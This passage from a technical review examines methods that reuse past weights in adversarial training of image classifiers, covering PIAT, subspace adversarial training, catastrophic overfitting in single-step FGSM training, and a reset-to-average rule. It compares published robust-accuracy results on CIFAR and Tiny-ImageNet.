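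On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained with PIAT had 48.80% accuracy under AutoAttack at the selected checkpoint and 47.97% at the last. Plain adversarial training gave 46.33% and 41.36%. The PIAT runs also included a new penalty for differences between the output scores on clean and altered images, after both were rescaled to the same length. That penalty alone gave 46.60%, so the interpolation probably accounts for most of the gain.

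Liu and colleagues tested the interpolation without this penalty on a Wide ResNet. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by 4.03 points under 20-step PGD, but by only 0.57 points under AutoAttack, from 47.78% to 48.35%. Both AutoAttack figures are well below the roughly 52% that selected checkpoints of similarly sized Wide ResNets reached with plain adversarial training in the WOT and ADR studies. The AutoAttack gains were larger with TRADES, from 50.38% to 53.73%, and on CIFAR-100, where accuracy with plain adversarial training rose from 23.99% to 29.47%. But the CIFAR-100 baseline is also weak, since Wu and colleagues reached 28.45% with a selected checkpoint.

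PIAT also improved vision transformers, for which there is little other evidence on reusing past weights. Combined with a training method designed for transformers, PIAT raised one pretrained model's AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 49.67% to 52.27% and its clean accuracy from 84.64% to 87.83%.

Liu and colleagues support the method with a theorem that the interpolated network's predictions stay closer to those of the previous weights when λ is near 1. This is true for small changes, but staying close to the previous weights' predictions protects against overfitting only if those weights have not already overfitted.

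### Training only in directions from early in the run

The early trajectory can also define the directions in which the weights may move. Li, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Subspace Adversarial Training*, do this in two phases. For training with ten-step PGD on CIFAR-10, the procedure is:

1. Train normally for 100 epochs, up to the first learning-rate cut, and save the weights twice per epoch. Including the initial weights, this gives 201 checkpoints.
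2. Subtract the mean of the checkpoints from each one, and compute the 120 perpendicular directions in which they vary most.
3. Go back to the initial weights and train for another 40 epochs. At each step, remove the part of the gradient that lies outside these directions.

The update is θ ← θ − ηPPᵀg, where P is the matrix whose columns are the 120 directions and g is the gradient. In a network with three weights whose checkpoints differed only in the first two, a gradient of (2, 1, 5) would become (2, 1, 0). ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, but the second phase can change them along only 120 independent directions.

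Every direction is a combination of differences between checkpoints, so the final weights are too:

θ = θ₀ + Σcᵢ(θᵢ − θ̄)

Here θ₀ is the initial state, θ̄ is the mean of the checkpoints, and training determines the coefficients cᵢ. The total coefficients on the checkpoints sum to 1, though some may be negative, so the method learns a combination of past states, as WOT does. Unlike WOT, it can learn that combination from ordinary training images, probably because all its directions come from before the network overfitted, whereas WOT has to filter changes made after the learning-rate cut.

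The table compares this method with plain training under AutoAttack, using variants of ResNet-18.

| Dataset | Plain, best → last | Subspace training, best → last |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 47.29% → 41.08% | 48.37% → 47.88% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.83% → 18.12% | 23.89% → 23.83% |

Subspace training also took less time, 4.9 hours instead of 7.0, because its two phases total 140 epochs instead of 200. Li and colleagues then replaced the ten-step attack in the second phase with a single-step attack at twice the usual budget. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose to 49.14%, and the total time fell to 3.9 hours.

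The method even worked when both phases used single-step attacks. Robustness under plain single-step training peaked at 37.55% and then fell to zero. The best subspace-trained network used 80 directions from the first 65 epochs of that run, before the collapse, and reached 44.20%, or 46.11% with twice the training budget, which took about an hour.

These results support the claim that a combination of states can beat every individual checkpoint. Robustness usually peaks after the first cut in this learning-rate schedule, so the 201 saved states were probably all less robust than the run's best checkpoint. A combination of them still beat that checkpoint by about a point. But the second phase adds 40 epochs of training, so the gain does not come from recombining old weights alone. Repeating the experiment with directions from after the cut would show whether the gain depends on the early part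 of the run.

Li and colleagues explain the benefit through the gradients of individual images, which grow sharply when a network overfits but stay small in the subspace. To use the method, though, researchers need to know roughly when overfitting will begin. On Tiny-ImageNet, single-step training collapsed at epoch 17, so checkpoints could come only from the first 16 epochs.

### Which past weights the methods rely on

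The methods make different assumptions about where in a run the useful weights lie.

| Method | Past weights it uses | What sets their influence |
|---|---|---|
| WOT | Changes over about four epochs, from epoch 100 onward | Loss on attacked held-out images |
| ADR | Mostly the last half epoch | A schedule that increases the teacher's share |
| Consistency penalty | Mostly the last 2.6 epochs, with the penalty starting at epoch 100 | The size of the penalty |
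| PIAT | The weights at the start of each epoch | A schedule that increases their share |
| Subspace training | The first 65 or 100 epochs | Loss on attacked training images |

Subspace training assumes that the useful directions appear before the network overfits, and it uses nothing from later in training. PIAT instead assumes that weights become more valuable as training goes on, which stops being true once robust accuracy starts to fall. ADR also gives later weights more influence, although its teacher may have overfitted by then. WOT makes the weakest assumption because it can reject any change using held-out images, but holding them out leaves less data for training.

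These methods use past weights in very different ways, but all of them reduce overfitting, which suggests that the age of the weights is not decisive. They all limit what the network learns late in training. WOT and PIAT shorten the weight changes, subspace training restricts them to a few directions, and the two teacher methods make the network less likely to memorize hard images.

The published gains do not show which approach is best, because the five studies measured them against plain networks of different strength. On CIFAR-10, the plain ResNet-18 networks had between 46.33% and 48.81% robust accuracy at their best checkpoints, and the two largest gains, for the consistency penalty and PIAT, came from the studies with the two weakest plain networks.

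## Sudden collapse in single-step training, and the average as a way back

Multi-step adversarial training usually ends with weights that are several points less robust than its best ones. In single-step training, robustness to multi-step attacks may vanish within an epoch and not return, leaving only the earlier weights robust. Single-step training is therefore a severe test of whether keeping earlier weights helps.

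### Why one attack step is cheap, and when it is enough

The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, replaces the small steps of PGD with one step of the full budget:

δ = ε · sign ∇ₓ ℓ( f(x; θ), y )

Ten-step PGD needs ten gradient computations for the attack and an eleventh for the weight update, while FGSM needs two in total. In practice the saving is smaller, about a factor of 3.5 in Pan and Yao's benchmark runs.

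If the loss is linear within the budget, one step finds the exact maximum. The loss at x + δ is then ℓ(x) + g · δ, where g is the gradient, and it is largest when every pixel value moves by ε in the direction of the sign of its gradient.

FGSM's single step can fail badly when the loss doesn't change linearly along it. Suppose changing one pixel value by 4/255 raises the loss from 1 to 3, but changing it by 8/255 lowers the loss to 0.5. FGSM follows the initial gradient straight to 8/255 and misses the peak, while PGD, with steps of 2/255, reaches it. A network with many such peaks looks robust when tested with FGSM, and FGSM images expose almost no errors for training to correct.

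### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, named the resulting failure catastrophic overfitting. One of their networks finished training with 85.18% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy under 50-step PGD. When they stopped the run just before the collapse, robust accuracy was 38.86%, but the network was undertrained and its clean accuracy was only 71.14%.

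The collapse is hard to notice during training because accuracy under the training attack rises. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) tracked a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and found that PGD accuracy fell from 40.1% to 0.0% around epoch 23, while accuracy under FGSM, the attack used in training, jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. The paper also compared the gradient at each image with the gradient at a random point nearby. At the collapse, the two were no longer aligned, as one would expect if the loss had become strongly curved.

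Starting FGSM from a random point raised the largest budget at which training worked from 6/255 to 9/255 in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments, but at 10/255 robust accuracy was again zero. Li, Jana and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training*, ran FGSM with a random start on 25 random seeds for up to 100 epochs, and every run collapsed by epoch 70.

The cause of the collapse is still in dispute. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares it to a backdoor, where a network learns to respond to a hidden trigger. Wei and colleagues found that a collapsed network had lost almost all the features shared between classes that it had learned earlier. They saw a milder form of this loss in robust overfitting. Most remedies change the attack or the loss function.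 *SORA* (2026), for example, describes methods that add random noise to the attack and methods that adapt its step size. Another approach is to use past weights.

### What happens to the weights

Pan retrained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM and saved the raw weights and their EMA every 100 batches. The EMA's decay rate was 0.9995, as in the benchmark. Across three seeds, the collapse came at epochs 19 to 21.

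Most of the damage happened between two checkpoints 100 batches apart, about a quarter of an epoch. The raw network's accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11%, while its clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the directions of the training attack and the PGD attack fell from 0.82 to 0.00. The averaged network's accuracy under PGD-10 stayed between 44% and 46% throughout the period Pan examined.

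More frequent measurements showed that the match between the two attack directions weakened over the 200 to 300 batches before robustness fell, which is too short a period for a check once per epoch to catch reliably. Of the validation images that the network had classified robustly, 16% became vulnerable at least 100 batches before the median one. The correct class tended to have only a small lead on these images. In a second training run, images became vulnerable in a similar order.

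Pan then examined the weights between the average w̄ and the raw weights w:

w(α) = w̄ + α(w − w̄)

This gives the average at α = 0 and the raw weights at α = 1. Pan did this for 12 pairs of checkpoints, six from before the collapse and six from after it, and reran the training attack at each point. The training loss changed by at most 7.5% along every line. On the lines to collapsed weights, robustness fell by 69 to 77%, mostly after α passed a point between 0.6 and 0.8.

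### Why training does not bring the weights back

A training step moves the weights by −η∇L, where η is the learning rate and L is the training loss. Along a direction v, the movement is −η(∇L · v), where ∇L · v is the slope of the loss in that direction. If the loss is nearly level between the average and the collapsed weights, the slope along that line is close to zero, so the step barely moves the weights back.

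The loss measures robustness only against the training attack. Once that attack stops fooling the network, the altered images are little harder to classify than clean ones, so training continues much as it would on clean images. This would also explain why clean accuracy rises.

The loss may change more along this path than 7.5% suggests. The benchmark trains with label smoothing of 0.4, so with ten classes even a perfect network has a loss above 1.44, while one that gives every class equal probability has a loss of 2.30. If Pan's measurement used the smoothed labels, 7.5% of the loss is 0.11 to 0.17, or 13 to 20% of the gap between those two losses. Robustness is still far more sensitive than the loss along this path, but perhaps five times more rather than the ten times Pan estimates.

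A level loss also can't explain why the weights move away. Pan attributes the movement to random noise in training. But in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's run, accuracy under the training attack doubled at the collapse, which would normally lower the training loss. Training may therefore push a plain FGSM network towards the collapse. Pan accepts that such a network's weights drift in a consistent direction.

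Pan's informal argument that the average escapes the drift also has a gap. In the second of three propositions, Pan claims that noise makes the variance of the raw displacement grow in proportion to the number of steps, T, while the variance of its running average shrinks as 1/T. These can't both be true of the same drifting weight. If a weight takes independent random steps of variance σ², its position after T steps has variance Tσ². The mean of its T positions has a variance of about Tσ²/3, which also grows with T, so averaging delays a random drift just as it delays a steady one. The 1/T rule applies to a weight that fluctuates around a fixed point and therefore doesn't drift away.

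### Resetting the weights to their average

Pan's remedy uses the average while it is still robust. After every epoch, the program does the following:

1. Measure the raw network's accuracy under PGD-10 on 1,000 validation images, which the benchmark already does to select a checkpoint.
2. Compare it with the highest value so far in the run.
3. If it is more than 8 points lower, replace the raw weights with the average and continue training from there.

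The program waits at least three epochs between resets and allows up to five per run. SWAAT resets after every epoch, whether or not anything has gone wrong.

The threshold of eight points is about halfway between two figures from observed runs. Over 600 epochs of healthy training, accuracy never fell more than 6.5 points below its previous best. In the first abnormal epoch of every collapse, it was at least 9.6 points below.

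Pan applies the rule to a stronger single-step method than plain FGSM. This method trains on the labels of the clean images and penalizes differences between the network's output scores on clean and altered images, image by image and across the whole batch. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, with one figure per run unless marked.

| Version | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
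| No reset | 7.48%, 7.57%, and an average of 50.67% for two other runs |
| Reset after a drop of 8 points | 50.19%, 50.40%, 50.61%, 50.60% |
| Reset after a drop of 5 points | 50.72%, 50.43%, 50.57%, 50.63% |
| Reset after a drop of 10 points | 7.94% |
| Reset after a drop of 12 points | 50.40%, 7.84% |
| Reset at a fixed epoch | 49.99% |
| Weak continuous pull towards the average | 50.45%, 50.29%, 50.39%, 7.14%, 50.11% |
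| Strong continuous pull towards the average | 8.15% |

With the 8-point rule, none of the four runs collapsed, and they averaged 50.45%. That is almost the same as the benchmark's 50.49% for multi-step training with averaged weights, and training took about half as long.

### What the controls add

The fixed-epoch control is the best evidence that the average itself rescues the run. Pan reset one seed to the average at epoch 18, just before its usual collapse, regardless of validation accuracy. The run finished at 49.99%, nearly as robust as with the rule. When Pan responded to the drop by changing the loss instead of resetting the weights, the run ended at 7.05%.

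Timing matters a great deal. The 10-point run was identical to an 8-point run until epoch 18. The 8-point rule triggered at the first abnormal epoch, and the 10-point rule triggered one epoch later, when the average included more of the collapsed weights. At a decay rate of 0.9995, one epoch of new weights makes up about 17% of the average, and two epochs make up about 32%. By then the average may still have been robust, but close enough to the collapsed weights for training to return to them.

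Every eight steps, the continuous version checks how much the averaged and raw networks' predictions differ on altered images, and pulls the raw weights towards the average accordingly. A strong pull ruined the run, probably because it also undid useful learning. The weak pull failed in one run of five, where the network deteriorated too slowly to trigger it. The 8-point rule rescued that run because it uses a direct measure of robustness.

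### How many collapses the reset prevented

The absence of collapses in the four runs with the rule is weaker evidence than it seems, because the rule triggered resets in only one of them and so cannot have saved the other three. Without the rule, two of the four runs collapsed, but one of those two seeds finished safely with the rule even though it never triggered a reset. Pan notes that small changes to the code, such as extra measurements, alter the random numbers and thus which seeds collapse. The rule therefore rescued only one run in the main comparison, using three or four resets (Pan gives both figures).

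Pan acknowledges that four runs is a small sample. Even if the true rate of collapse were still 53% with the rule, all four runs would avoid collapse about 5% of the time. The formal runs on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet add no evidence about the reset because it was never triggered in them.

The rule can also miss a collapse. In one run, validation accuracy stayed at 59% under PGD-10 while test accuracy fell to 25.6% under 50-step PGD. These test figures match those of one of the two runs that collapsed without the rule, so the rule could probably have caught only the other collapse. Pan suggests that the network had memorized the validation images, but this is puzzling because the program holds them out of training.

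Checkpoint selection also failed in those two runs. Both must have passed through robust weights, yet the checkpoints with the best validation scores had about 92% clean accuracy and less than 8% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. PGD-10 is too weak to measure a collapsed network's robustness reliably. A three-step attack was even weaker, measuring 86% robust accuracy on a network that PGD-10 defeated. It is safer to test the top checkpoints of a single-step run with AutoAttack before choosing one.

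### Why plain averaging collapsed in earlier work

Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Fast Adversarial Training with Prior-Guided Knowledge*, had reached a more pessimistic conclusion about averaging. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 110 epochs, using FGSM with a random start, and report these AutoAttack results:

| Weights | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 37.07% | 0.00% |
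| EMA with a fixed decay rate of 0.999 | 45.15% | 0.00% |
| EMA with a decay rate that depends on the attack | 46.63% | 46.57% |

The best average was 8 points more robust than the best raw checkpoint, far above the usual gain of 0.5 to 1.5 points in multi-step training. A likely reason is that the learning rate stayed at 0.1 until epoch 100, while single-step training with a random start collapsed around epoch 70. Every robust raw checkpoint was therefore noisy, and averaging had a lot of noise to remove. This is good evidence that a combination of checkpoints can be more robust than any single checkpoint when a run fails before its learning rate falls.

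But the average had lost all its robustness by the end of training. Jia and colleagues explain that nearly all the weights late in such a run are collapsed ones. With a decay rate of 0.999, weights from before epoch 70 have practically disappeared from the average by epoch 110.

Their remedy is to give collapsed weights less influence. For each batch, they divide the accuracy on altered images by the accuracy on clean ones:

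Λ = accuracy on altered images / accuracy on clean images

If a network classifies 80% of clean images and 48% of altered ones correctly, Λ is 0.6. After a collapse, Λ is close to 1 because the training attack no longer works. The decay rate keeps its normal value κ while Λ is below a threshold ν, and becomes κΛ/ν when Λ is at or above it. This change is meant to preserve more of the old average.

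In practice this is close to an on/off switch. With κ = 0.999, the formula gives a decay rate above 1 as soon as Λ is about 0.1% higher than ν. A rate above 1 would subtract the new weights from the average, so the program presumably caps it at 1, which skips the update. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) makes the switch explicit by updating the average only while the attack is strong enough. The final average had 46.53% robust accuracy, whereas a plain EMA and a "self-ensemble" EMA, apparently SEAT's, both ended at 0.0%.

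Skipping updates amounts to early stopping for the average. If the raw weights never recover, the average stays as it was before the collapse and the remaining epochs are wasted. Jia and colleagues' best and last results are nearly identical, which is consistent with this. Pan's reset lets training continue from robust weights, so the later epochs can still be useful. Pan's runs reach higher accuracy, but they also use a stronger underlying training method, so the comparison can't isolate how much the reset helps.

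The switch makes little difference when training doesn't collapse. On a more stable single-step method, final robust accuracy was 49.0% without averaging, 49.08% with a plain EMA and 49.56% with a selective EMA.

### A delay of varying length

These results don't contradict Pan's measurements, because the two teams tested at different times. Pan's last pair of checkpoints came at most about 600 batches after the collapse, when collapsed weights made up no more than 26% of the average. Jia and colleagues tested theirs about 40 epochs after the collapse.

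Pan's interpolation gives a rough estimate of how long after the raw weights the average should collapse. Robustness fell mainly after the weights had moved 60 to 80% of the way to the collapsed ones. If the raw weights stay where they collapsed, an EMA with a decay rate of 0.9995 covers that distance in about 5 to 8 epochs. In the benchmark's collapsed runs on CIFAR-10, the average collapsed 6 to 24 epochs after the raw weights in four cases and not at all in the other seven. In those seven, the raw weights may have kept changing direction, as Pan argues, or collapsed too late for the average to follow before training ended.

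The reset works only while the average is still robust and training can stay near it. Plain FGSM training does not meet the second condition. With the reset rule it reached 38.34%, about the same as the benchmark's 37.28% for plain FGSM, and without a limit on resets, the rule reset the weights 68 times in 100 epochs. The continuous pull ended at 0.00%. So Pan's detailed measurements of a robust average come from a method that resetting could not fix. Resetting also failed with a variant of Pan's method that needs less compute. All three runs ended below 8%. According to Pan, the variant's weights never settled in a robust region, so the average kept drifting too.

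### Recovery without past weights

Collapsed weights can also recover if the attack becomes strong again. Li and colleagues checked robust accuracy every 20 batches, and when it dropped by more than 10 points, they trained on ten-step PGD images until it recovered. Recovery took only a few batches, and the method worked even for FGSM without a random start. A network tested right after such a recovery had 38.68% to 41.05% robust accuracy under four attacks.

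Training therefore stops pushing the network back towards robustness because the attack is too weak, and the push returns when the attack can find the network's errors again. Over a full run, this method reached 48.43% accuracy under 50-step PGD, compared with 46.14% for a shorter run with random starts alone and 51.74% for multi-step training. It needs occasional multi-step attacks and more frequent checks than Pan's reset, but it doesn't depend on the average still being robust.
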